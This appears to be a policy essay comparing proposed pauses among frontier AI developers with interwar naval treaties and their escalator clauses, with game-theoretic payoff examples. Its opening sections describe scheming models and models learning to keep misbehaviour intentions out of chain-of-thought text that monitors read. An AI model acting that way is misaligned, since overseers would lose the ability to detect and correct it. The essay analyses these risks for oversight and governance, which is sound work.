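# Conditional Moratoria and Escalator Clauses as Precedents for AI Restraint

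## Conditional restraint and the problem of unseen training choices

Conditional restraint is the practice of holding back from something one could do, for as long as a stated condition holds. Governments have practised it with battleships and nuclear tests, and biologists with certain experiments on genes. During 2026, frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, began to discuss it for themselves. A developer might accept a burdensome training practice if its rivals did too, but it cannot see whether they have. In late November 2026, OpenAI complained of this in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wrote that it was making weighty safety decisions without knowing whether other developers worked to comparable standards, and that pausing its own training that September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

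### The training choices at issue

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of writing (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that pretraining yields. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, comes next. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training shifts the model toward whatever scored well. The grader is often another language model that reads a transcript of the attempt.

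Many current models write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI explains in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that it uses reinforcement learning to teach models to do this. If the grader scores only the answer or the action, training shapes the reasoning indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the chain of thought may then contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. A separate automated monitor can read the text and flag or block what looks harmful.

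That matters most for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Ordinary testing is a poor defence, because a scheming model would behave well in the tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing whether models could scheme and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will first examine the claim that training did not reward such subversion.

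Several training practices might help, but each has a drawback. One is to keep reward graders from seeing the chain of thought. If a grader penalizes reasoning in which the model plans to cheat, the model can raise its score either by no longer planning to cheat or by no longer writing the plan down, and the grader cannot tell which happened. Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that if nobody grades the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive in training to hide bad aims there. But the developer gives up a direct way to correct bad reasoning. It also has to keep the reasoning separate from the model's messages to people, tools and other AI systems, which do need supervision, and Pachocki concedes that this boundary is blurring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer, "all else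 equal", not to train chains of thought to "look nice", but all else will seldom be equal for a developer in a race.

Developers have also broken this rule by accident. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI found that graders had read the reasoning in some of its training, including 1.5% of the attempts by one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made the same mistake in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. Redwood thought serious damage was unlikely, and estimated perhaps a 3% chance that OpenAI's models had learned to leave out alarming statements about their own aims. OpenAI caught the error only after it built a tool to scan its past training runs. A few months earlier, a company in that position could not have honestly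 assured a rival that it had followed the rule, even if it wanted to.

Another practice is to slow a training run or postpone a larger one. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down and how well it can control what it writes, both of which make monitoring harder. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over what it writes. They call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. In an earlier paper from the same company, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reinforcement learning at the scales of the day did not seem to do much harm. That paper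 also found that a smaller model, left to reason for longer, could match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but needed more computing for every answer. It calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax". Slower scaling therefore gives developers more time in which monitors still work, but they must use more computing or lose competitive position.

A developer could also do extra work on alignment, the effort to make a model try to do the right thing by human standards, before it starts the next model. Pachocki describes two main methods. Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but may fail in situations that training did not cover. Or they can choose pretraining data that encourages good character, but later training on very hard goals can weaken that character as the model learns to use decent-sounding thoughts to serve the goal.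 More time would let researchers look for both failures. Finding them early would help because developers train new models partly on the output of old ones and may pass a fault along, but the rival would release its next model while this work went on.

The case for all of these practices rests more on reasoning about what training rewards than on any measured reduction in scheming. A developer is therefore being asked to make a known sacrifice for an uncertain benefit, part of which it would lose if a rival kept training as before. It can buy access to the rival's finished model, but it cannot tell from the model's answers what a grader saw during training a year earlier. Anthropic observes in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

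### Three kinds of condition, and two ways out

A party can make its restraint conditional on a rival's. Anthropic, for example, has said it expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Whether such an arrangement works depends on whether each party can see what the other is doing.

Restraint can also depend on the conduct of a state or developer outside the agreement whose actions affect its members. American developers and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If such a condition fails, no member has cheated, and all of them may still want to keep most of the agreement.

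The condition may instead concern evidence about a danger. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed such a scheme, which Nicholas Felstead (2026) describes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models once notified. All resume when the danger has fallen below a defined threshold. Somebody has to judge the tests, and the judge's standing matters as much as the threshold. The scheme also still depends on rivals' conduct, since each developer must trust the others to report their failures.

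How restraint ends depends on its legal form. A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, usually declared by the parties rather than set by treaty. When its condition fails, the activity resumes and little remains of the arrangement. An escalator clause is a treaty term that lets a party exceed a limit, after notice, if a stated event occurs, while the treaty stays in force. That event is the trigger, and the rules on notice, reasons, consultation and the size of the increase are the exit terms.

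Suppose several developers agree to cap the size of their pretraining runs and to keep graders away from the chain of thought. An outside developer then begins a much larger run. With an escalator clause, the members could raise the cap by a stated amount and still keep graders away from the chain of thought. If they could only withdraw from the agreement, the outsider's run could lead them to abandon both promises, even though it affected only the cap. Anthropic similarly says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

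### A worked example

Suppose two developers must each choose between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented and combine everything a developer cares about, including safety and money.

| Payoff to a developer that | if its rival restrains | if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| restrains | 4 | 0 |
| races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, since it yields nothing if the rival races. Racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint does at least as well when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of restraining would still expect more from racing (2.6) than from restraint (2.4), even though both developers prefer joint restraint to every other outcome. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter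 that asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. In Felstead's view, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow, which in the example means that *p* was too low.

If racing alone yields 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint could match that only if *p* were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability, so racing is always better in a single round. Even a developer certain of its rival's restraint would get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back.

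Game theorists call the original version a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but may each settle for a hare, and the altered version a Prisoner's Dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, pairs the adoption of safe practices with the Stag Hunt and capability races with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Axios also used the Prisoner's Dilemma to describe the developers' position on a slowdown. A developer could well be in both games at once. It gives up fairly little by keeping graders away from the chain of thought, and a rival that cheats on this gains little. But halting a large training run is expensive, and a rival that carries on may gain a great deal.

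Verification can do more good in a Stag Hunt than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to hold back once it sees that the other is doing so. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer that sees its rival holding back can win by continuing. Anthropic's essay has elements of both games. Its offer to slow down if others verifiably do so implies that Anthropic prefers joint restraint to racing alone. But the essay also warns that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous" because whoever continues could inherit the lead, which implies that some developers may prefer to race alone.

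A penalty can turn one game into the other. If a lone racer had to forfeit 2, its payoff of 5 would drop back to 3 and the threshold of 2/3 would return. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a similar arrangement, in which two competitors may promise each other to act safely and punish a broken promise. In the United States, such a contract might be illegal. Felstead warns that courts could treat a pause among competitors as a plain restriction of output, and that the features that would make the pause hold, such as notification, verification and consequences for defection, would also be evidence of an unlawful agreement.

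Good exit terms raise a different payoff in the table, the one for restraining alone. A party that can respond quickly once it discovers that a rival is racing loses less by having trusted the rival. In the original game, raising this payoff from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Exit terms can therefore make parties more willing to restrain themselves.

### What the example leaves out

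Real developers interact repeatedly. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which some players act safely in the first round and then copy their rival's last move. Against such a rival in the harsher game, racing every round yields 1 more than acting safely in the first round but 2 less in every later round, because both sides then race. If the chance of another round is at least 1/3, racing every round brings no net gain on average.

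This assumes that the rival notices cheating. Suppose instead that it has only some chance of noticing in each round, and races from then on once it does. If there is a 50% chance of another round, the rival must notice at least half the time to deter cheating. If the chance of another round is 90%, noticing about one time in eighteen is enough. Restraint can therefore survive poor verification in a long relationship. But AI development may not offer a long relationship if the first developer to reach some decisive capability takes most of the prize, and the same model includes such a prize.

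Reputation extends the effect beyond the two players. A developer that has kept difficult promises gives others a reason to raise their estimate of *p*, and one that breaks a promise may lose the trust of customers, regulators or its own staff. Axios counted more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies who had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, so losing the trust of staff could seriously hurt a developer.

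The risk of disaster also changes the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe play is the better move in every round, and two unsafe players do better per round than two safe ones. But over the whole race, players who are always unsafe run a growing risk of losing everything. Two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so a risk above roughly 13% leaves both worse off. In that game, the risk falls on the player who takes it. A scheming model could also harm the cautious developer, in which case a developer's own caution protects it less and a developer that races ignores part of the harm it causes.

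The table also omits outside powers. If a third developer's progress cut the value of joint restraint from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stayed the same, restraint would fail at every value of *p*, even though neither party had broken its commitment.

### The historical cases

The cases that follow differ in what restraint depended on and in how easily outsiders could see a breach. In Washington in 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. A treaty signed in London in 1930 added an escalator clause, and the parties to its 1936 successor invoked a similar clause in 1938 because of Japan, which had left the system. These treaties give the clearest record of states dropping one limit while keeping the rest. They also covered warships, which take years to build in yards that foreigners can watch.

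From 1958 to 1961 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or any agreed inspection. Each made its restraint depend on the others', and small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so this case is closest to the position of AI developers. The test moratoria since 1992 are a useful comparison because they have lasted for decades even though the 1996 treaty meant to replace them has never entered into force.

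In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the hazards better. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with graded safety precautions. The moratorium was conditional on evidence about a danger, and because the research took place in ordinary laboratories, rivals could not easily have detected a violation.

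## The Washington treaty of 1922 and the escalator clause of 1930

Five naval powers signed the Washington treaty on 6 February 1922. It dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that exceeded 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. The text, which ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) reproduces from the American diplomatic papers, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3, which became shorthand for the treaty. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. If every ship were the maximum size, the United States and Britain could have fifteen each, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each.

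The five powers also gave up their existing building programmes, agreed to scrap named ships, and, with a few exceptions, promised to lay down no new capital ships for ten years. The American sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked. In his 1966 doctoral thesis, *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, Ernest Andrade doubts that Congress would ever have paid to complete the large programme it had authorized in 1916.

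Aircraft carriers had their own total tonnage limits, again in the ratio 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. All other warships were limited only individually, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, so a navy could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it could afford. The treaty limit soon became a design target. From 1922, American naval policy called for new cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns.

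All these weights were in standard displacement, the weight of a ship fully manned, armed and ready for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water. Because fuel did not count, a navy that had to cross oceans could build long-range ships without giving up guns or armour. The definition also made a ship's treaty weight hard for foreigners to check.

### Leaving the Washington treaty

A power that wanted relief from the limits could use three articles. Under Article XXI, it could call the others to a conference if, in its own judgment, "any change of circumstances" had materially affected its naval security. The conference could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement, so the power remained bound if the others refused.

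Under Article XXII, a power at war could give notice and suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended, if it thought the war affected its naval defence. The other powers then had to consult about temporary changes, and if they could not agree, each could suspend its obligations too. Even a power at war could not turn ships marked for scrapping back into warships, or seize for its own use warships that its yards were building for another country.

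Under Article XXIII, any one of the five powers could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, though the treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936. All five had to meet in conference within a year of the notice.

The Washington treaty therefore had no escalator clause in the later sense. A signatory alarmed by a fleet built outside the treaty could only have asked for an amendment or, in time, ended the whole agreement.

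### Why the London treaty needed one

The powers tried to extend the limits to smaller ships at Geneva in 1927 and failed. According to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), an essay on a naval history site, the Americans wanted a limit of around 250,000 tons of cruisers, while the British thought they needed 70 cruisers to protect their trade and wanted at least twice that tonnage. Japan wanted a better ratio than the 60% it had received under the Washington treaty, because its planners had calculated that they needed 70% of an enemy's strength to win in home waters.

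The next conference, in London in 1930, succeeded in part because the Depression had strained every government's finances. Part III of the resulting treaty set limits on all the smaller classes of warship, which the parties were to reach by 31 December 1936:

| Tons of standard displacement | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
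| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but not this one. They were rivals in the Mediterranean, where Britain also had to keep a fleet. If either of them built heavily, Britain would still be bound by limits that they had not accepted. *Competitive Naval Policies*, a 1936 editorial in the New Zealand Herald, described the escalator clause as an afterthought that the three remaining parties devised after France and Italy stayed out. Without the clause, Britain might well have refused to accept limits on destroyers, the ships it needed most against submarines.

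### How Article 21 worked

The escalator clause, Article 21, is a single long paragraph, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives in full. New construction by any power that had not joined Part III could trigger it, including construction by France, Italy, Germany or the Soviet Union. Other threats, such as a diplomatic crisis or the movement of an existing fleet, could not. The clause also did not cover construction by the United States, Britain or Japan, so if one of the three cheated, the other two could not use it in response.

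The new construction had to materially affect the requirements of a party's national security "in the opinion of that Party". No court or committee reviewed that opinion, and the treaty did not specify how many foreign ships would justify it. Article XXI of the Washington treaty also relied on a party's own opinion, but it only allowed that party to call a meeting, whereas the 1930 clause allowed it to act.

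A party invoking the escalator clause first had to notify the other two parties of the increase it needed, the categories of ship involved, and its reasons. It was then entitled to make the increase, and the others could not veto it. The treaty set no waiting period or limit on the size of the increase, and did not require it to bear any relation to what the outside power had built.

The prospect of matching increases restrained each party. Once one had given notice, the other two could make a proportionate increase in the same category or categories. A party that raised its limit therefore gained on the outside power, but not on its partners if they matched the increase. The three also had to consult promptly through diplomatic channels, but only after the right to increase had arisen.

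"Proportionate" could mean an equal percentage increase. If Britain added 40,000 tons to its 150,000 tons of destroyers, an increase of 26.7%, the United States, with the same limit, could also add 40,000 tons. Japan could add 26.7% of 105,500 tons, or about 28,100. The ratio between the three destroyer fleets would stay the same. The limits on cruisers and submarines, the rules on the size of individual ships, and the Washington treaty's limits on battleships would also stay the same. Capital ships lay outside Part III, so no country could use Article 21 to build more of them.

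### The Senate's doubts

American senators and admirals worried about the word "category" in the clause. A party could match an increase in the same category, but the treaty divided the cruiser category into heavy and light sub-categories, so it was unclear whether the United States could respond to new British light cruisers with heavy ones.

American officers mostly wanted heavy cruisers because they expected to fight far from their bases and thought the 6-inch gun much inferior to the 8-inch. Rear Admiral Samuel Robison told the Senate's naval committee that at 6,000 yards an 8-inch shell would pierce nearly 10 inches of armour and a 6-inch shell about 4. If the United States could answer a British increase in light cruisers by building heavy ones, the increase would leave it better off. Otherwise, it would have to match Britain in ships its admirals did not want.

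The committee heard 25 witnesses in May 1930, before the Senate had approved the treaty. The U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), an abstract of their testimony, shows that the men who had to apply the treaty disagreed about what it allowed. The secretary of the navy, Charles Adams, and Rear Admiral Hilary Jones thought the United States could build heavy cruisers in reply. Admiral William Pratt, who had advised the American delegation in London and would soon head the Navy, thought it could build only light ones, and two other officers agreed with him.

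Senators George Moses and Hiram Bingham proposed a reservation that would have let the United States answer an increase in any category it wished. Andrade thinks this and similar reservations would have wrecked the treaty, and were probably meant to. The Senate approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9, but nobody resolved the ambiguity in Article 21. An almost identical question had arisen over Article 19, on the replacement of old ships, and the three governments exchanged notes agreeing that "category" there also meant sub-category. When the governments deposited their ratifications in October 1930, the United States declared that this was their only side agreement about the treaty's meaning, so they had none on Article 21.

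The right to match was also worth less to a government that would not pay for ships. In May 1930 Representative Fred Britten introduced a bill to build the American fleet up to the new limits, but Congress did not act on it, and President Hoover opposed such programmes. In the treaty's first years the United States did not fill its allowance, so its right to exceed it is unlikely to have alarmed anyone.

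### Article 21 in use, 1936

Andrade writes that the ambiguity never became a practical matter because the escalator clause "was never invoked". The diplomatic record contradicts him. U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*, the official summary of its correspondence for 1936, records two British invocations and one Japanese, along with the American replies:

| Date in 1936 | Party | Step |
|---|---|---|
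| 15 July | Britain | Invokes Article 21 to keep 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers |
| 14 August | United States | Announces that it will use its matching right |
| 31 August | Japan | Announces that it will keep excess destroyers and submarines |
| 10 September | United States | Objects that Japan cannot keep the submarines unless it invokes Article 21 itself |
| 24 December | Britain | Invokes Article 21 to keep excess cruisers |
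| 28 December | Japan | Invokes Article 21 to keep 15,598 tons of submarines |
| 29 December | United States, Japan | Answer Britain on cruisers |
| 30 December | United States | Claims a proportionate increase in submarines |

Britain had not wanted to use the clause. It had too many old destroyers, most delivered between 1917 and 1919, and the treaty required it to scrap enough of them to get down to 150,000 tons by the end of 1936. In May it sent the United States and Japan memoranda asking for an informal arrangement instead. Nelson Evening Mail's *London Naval Treaty* (1936), a newspaper report of that month, predicted that Japan would want to keep some of its 74,000 tons of submarines as compensation.

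The American government preferred the formal route. In June, Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, told his ambassador in London that it would be better for Britain to invoke Article 21, and that the United States reserved the right to keep a proportionate tonnage of its own. Hull's telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, gives no reason, but the clause had a plain advantage. It made the American right to match automatic, whereas an informal favour to Britain would have left each party to bargain for its own share. Later that month, according to Hansard (1936), the First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Samuel Hoare, told the Commons that the government was still considering the step. The government invoked the article three weeks later.

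The British case fitted the trigger reasonably well. The New Zealand Herald cited more than 70 submarines that European powers outside the limits had laid down or planned. Germany, one of those powers, had begun laying down submarines in 1935, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Britain had then agreed that Germany could build up to 35% of British naval strength. So Britain was partly responding to construction it had accepted, and Article 21 did not prevent this. The newspaper also mentioned emergency measures in the Mediterranean, which alone would not have been a valid ground.

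Japan's response strained the clause further. Ambassador Hirosi Saito told Hull that Japan would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines above its limits, according to a September press report in the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1936). The total, 26,657 tons, was just under the 28,100 tons of destroyers that a proportionate increase would have allowed. Japan seems to have taken an increase proportionate to Britain's and used more than half of it for submarines. But Britain had specified only destroyers and was alarmed by the prospect of more Japanese submarines. The American government objected that Japan had no legal right to the extra submarines unless it invoked Article 21 itself. Six years earlier, Moses and Bingham had wanted the United States to have much the same freedom that it now denied Japan.

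Japan gave way on the procedure, invoking the clause in its own name on 28 December, and kept the submarines. Two days later the Americans claimed a proportionate increase in submarines. In the autumn Britain had hoped to keep some old C-class cruisers without a formal notice, but the United States insisted on a strict application of Article 21, so Britain also gave notice, on Christmas Eve. Japan answered by keeping an old cruiser, the *Tsushima*. The Americans claimed a proportionate increase, but they had no over-age cruisers to keep, as the Evening Star's *British Naval Strength* (1936) had reported some days before.

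The United States appears to have used the British increase to enlarge its own allowance under another article. Article 17 let a party transfer tonnage from light cruisers to destroyers, up to a tenth of the destroyer limit. In November the United States said that it would keep 19,000 more tons of destroyers in this way. A tenth of the original limit was only 15,000 tons, but 19,000 is exactly a tenth of the 190,000 tons that Article 21 now allowed. The United States ended with 209,000 tons of destroyers to Britain's 190,000. The escalator clause therefore preserved the ratio only as long as no other provision depended on the size of the limit.

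All three governments that gave notice under the clause used it to keep old ships they would otherwise have had to scrap, and none used it to build new ones. The limits applied to the tonnage each navy had on 31 December 1936, the day Part III expired. Without Article 21, Britain would have had to finish scrapping 40,000 tons of destroyers just as it became free to keep as many as it liked. That may explain why some historians have overlooked these notices. It also makes them weak evidence that an escalator clause can preserve a treaty, because the limits were about to expire anyway. They are better evidence that the procedure worked, since three increasingly suspicious governments gave notice of their increases, argued about the wording and accepted the stricter reading, when all of them could have waited a few days and ignored it.

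The New Zealand Herald's editorial was gloomier. It said that a problem that began in the Mediterranean had spread to the Pacific, and that a legitimate safeguard had become "an instrument of disquiet". It suspected that the United States and Japan were really more concerned with each other than with British destroyers. Neither had to give its reasons, because once one party had given notice, the others could respond without any further trigger.

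### What rivals could see

The treaties required each power to report its own ships and made no provision for inspection. Under the Washington treaty, a power had to tell the others when it authorized a replacement capital ship or aircraft carrier, when it laid the keel and when it completed the ship, and to give the ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draught. The London treaty required much the same information for smaller ships, plus the calibre of the largest gun, within a month of laying the keel and again within a month of completion.

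Rivals could check much of this. The issue of the U.S. Naval Institute's journal that reported Saito's notice also reported which American yards had won destroyer contracts, what each ship would cost, the names of the new submarines and the planned launch date of the carrier *Enterprise*. Japan built less openly, but a large hull on a slipway was hard to hide, and an experienced observer could count a finished ship's guns and estimate their size. A country therefore could not have concealed an extra battleship for long, though it could more easily conceal that a ship declared at 10,000 tons weighed 12,000.

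A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so its depth in the water shows its total weight. But that total includes fuel, which the treaty weight left out. Suppose a cruiser is 600 feet long and 65 feet wide, and its hull fills 70% of that rectangle at the waterline. Each extra foot of depth displaces another 27,300 cubic feet of sea water, which weighs about 780 tons. An illicit 2,000 tons of armour would therefore make the ship lie about two and a half feet deeper, but so would 2,000 tons of oil, and an observer in the harbour could not tell which had been added.

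The Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia*, whose declared weight was within the 10,000-ton limit, is the best-known proof that this happened. In the usual account, an explosion of aviation fuel damaged the ship off Tangier in August 1936, and the crew took it to Gibraltar for repairs. In a dry dock, an engineer can work out a ship's weight by measuring the hull below the waterline and checking what is on board. The British dockyard found that the *Gorizia* was well over the limit. The ship had been in service for nearly five years, and Britain learned this only because an accident had brought it to a British dockyard.

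Britain had no specific remedy after that discovery. Neither treaty set a penalty for an overweight ship, and the Washington treaty provided only for the conference on changed circumstances, which by then would have met a few months before the treaty expired.

The Naval Gazing essay grants that Japan, Italy and Germany all cheated extensively, though it names no particular ship. It argues that the treaties still limited how far they could go. A "10,000-ton" cruiser of about 12,000 tons was a real advantage, but it was much less dangerous than a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns. This seems right for the limits that foreigners could check by eye. Observers would have noticed 10-inch guns at once, so cheating had to stay within the margin they could not measure. That margin depended on how well rivals could estimate a ship's weight, which the treaties did nothing to improve.

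### Japan's notice

Japan gave formal notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, so the other powers did not have to detect its departure. It sent the notice in December 1934 to the United States, which held the treaty. Under Article XXIII the treaty could end no earlier than 31 December 1936, and December 1934 was the last month in which a notice could end it on that date. All five powers, including Japan, remained bound for the next two years. They had to confer within a year of the notice, and the conference opened in London on 9 December 1935, according to the U.S. State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*.

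Politics in Japan had turned against the treaties well before this. Andrade argues that the London treaty itself helped Japan's militarists in their long struggle with the civilian government. In September 1931 the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria. The American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, wrote in February 1932 that the naval limits depended on the other treaties signed at the Washington conference, including one on China, and that violating one endangered them all. On that view, the naval agreement depended on peace in the Far East, which had already broken down before any navy seriously exceeded its limits.

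At the conference, Japan wanted to end the ratio. It proposed abolishing battleships and aircraft carriers, which it considered offensive weapons, and giving itself equality in cruisers and smaller ships. When Britain and the United States refused to change the ratio, the Japanese delegation withdrew. The remaining powers went on to a looser treaty in March 1936, which limited the size of ships but not their number.

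Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation, regretted in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that Japan and Italy had not signed the new treaty. He also told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Washington treaty "has been denounced because of its rigidity", and that a more flexible one might last longer. He had a point, since a power unhappy with its allowance could only persuade four others to amend the treaty or end it entirely. But Japan objected to the ratio, which an escalator clause like Article 21 preserved by letting every party increase in proportion. The London treaty had such a clause, and Japan had made clear in 1930 that it would not be bound by that treaty after 1936 either. More flexible terms could have helped a party that feared outsiders, but they had much less to offer one that rejected the ratio its partners insisted on.

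The other powers knew two years ahead exactly when the limits would lapse, and could negotiate a replacement while the old rules still held. Japan seems to have wanted to leave without a visible breach, since it was still invoking Article 21 three days before the end. Evening Post's *Naval Freedom* (1937) reported that in his New Year message Admiral Nagano, the navy minister, welcomed his country's release from an unjust restriction. Although Japan had secretly built overweight ships, it had otherwise waited for the limits to lapse, which was a small burden for a power determined to build.

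Because one notice ended the whole treaty, the powers also lost promises they might have kept. Article XIX had barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new fortifications and naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. In September 1936 Britain proposed renewing it, with a change that would let each country modernize and extend its existing defences. The U.S. State Department summary indicates that Japan was willing to join, but the American government declined. American admirals had disliked the article for years, and several had told the Senate in 1930 that the United States had accepted it in exchange for the 5:3 ratio with Japan. Once the ratio was gone, their government had little reason to keep the article, and the ban expired with the battleship limits at midnight on 31 December.

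## The 1936 London treaty and the escalation of 1938

Britain, the United States and France signed the new treaty on 25 March 1936. It replaced the old ratio with limits on the size and guns of each ship, and required the parties to tell one another what they planned to build. *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (New Zealand General Assembly, 1936) gives the full text.

The treaty limited capital ships to 35,000 tons of standard displacement, aircraft carriers to 23,000 tons and submarines to 2,000 tons. Until 1943 it also barred the parties from building heavy cruisers, light cruisers above 8,000 tons, and big-gun ships between 10,000 and 17,500 tons. The last ban presumably stopped anyone from building a small battleship to hunt other navies' cruisers.

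The 1936 treaty required more notice than those of 1922 and 1930, which mostly had governments report ships as they laid them down. In the first four months of each year, every party had to send the others its building programme. At least four months before laying a keel, it also had to send about fifteen particulars of the ship, including its length, beam, draught, horsepower and speed. A naval architect could use these to check whether the declared tonnage was plausible. If the design changed in any important way before the keel was laid, the four months began again. A rival could therefore respond before construction started. But the information went only to the other parties, who had to keep it confidential until the builder published it.

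### Four ways out

The drafters wrote separate release clauses for separate kinds of trouble:

| Article | Trigger | What a party could then do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6(2) | Cruiser building by any power that, in the party's opinion, materially affected its security | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, including heavy ones | None beyond the usual notice |
| 24 | The party was at war and thought its naval defence materially affected | Suspend any or all of its obligations | None |
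| 25 | An outside power authorized, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns until the treaty expired, and change its building programme | Three months |
| 26 | Any other change of circumstances that, in the party's opinion, materially affected its security | Change its building programme for the current year | Three months |

Article 25 was the closest successor to the 1930 escalator clause. A party that proposed to depart from the limits had to tell the others exactly how far and why, and all the parties then had to consult to try to keep departures to a minimum. After three months, unless they had agreed otherwise, every party was free to depart, including those that had not given notice. Unlike the 1930 clause, Article 25 required consultation before a party could exceed a limit, so the others had a chance to influence the size of the increase,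 though they still had no veto.

The trigger was also stricter. A party could still judge for itself how large a departure it needed, but it could begin one only if a ship that broke the limits had been built or at least authorized. Article 26 did not require such a ship, but it released a party only from its announced programme, so a government with suspicions and no proof could build more battleships than it had planned but not bigger ones. In 1938 the United States and Britain would have liked to build bigger battleships, as Article 25 allowed, without needing proof of a ship that broke the limits.

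### The gun-calibre rule

Article 4 had a separate mechanism for guns. It limited capital ships to 14-inch guns, but the limit would revert to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers failed to agree to it before the treaty came into force, and in any case by 1 April 1937. The higher limit was a default that would take effect if one government did nothing, and no party had to give notice, offer reasons or judge anyone's intentions. Writers often call this provision the escalator clause and suppose that it also raised the tonnage limit, a mistake that Navy General Board, a naval history site, corrects.

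Britain had pressed for the smaller gun, largely to save money. American planners, who distrusted Japan, disliked it. At the end of March 1937, Japan declined to accept it. According to *Naval Building*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, the Tokyo correspondent of *The Times* explained that Japan would not limit the quality of ships unless the powers also limited their quantity.

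The deadline suited the Americans better than the British. According to Navy General Board, the Admiralty had hoped to put 16-inch guns on its 1937 battleships, but it had to order the guns by late 1936 and Japan would not give its answer early. Britain therefore built three more ships with 14-inch guns, in addition to the two it had already begun. The United States, on a slightly later schedule, could give its new *North Carolina* class 16-inch guns. Japan obstructed Britain merely by waiting for the deadline to pass. A default of this kind protects a party only if the deadline falls before that party must commit its money.

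### Reports and refusals, 1936 to February 1938

The powers had warnings well before they acted. In December 1936 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported that foreign naval attachés there thought Japan might build one or more battleships of up to 50,000 tons. A ship that size could make existing battleships obsolete and so give a smaller fleet parity in quality. Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, added that his British colleague had told him in confidence that the Japanese navy was testing 18-inch guns. Grew thought nothing would be lost by frankly asking the Japanese what they intended.

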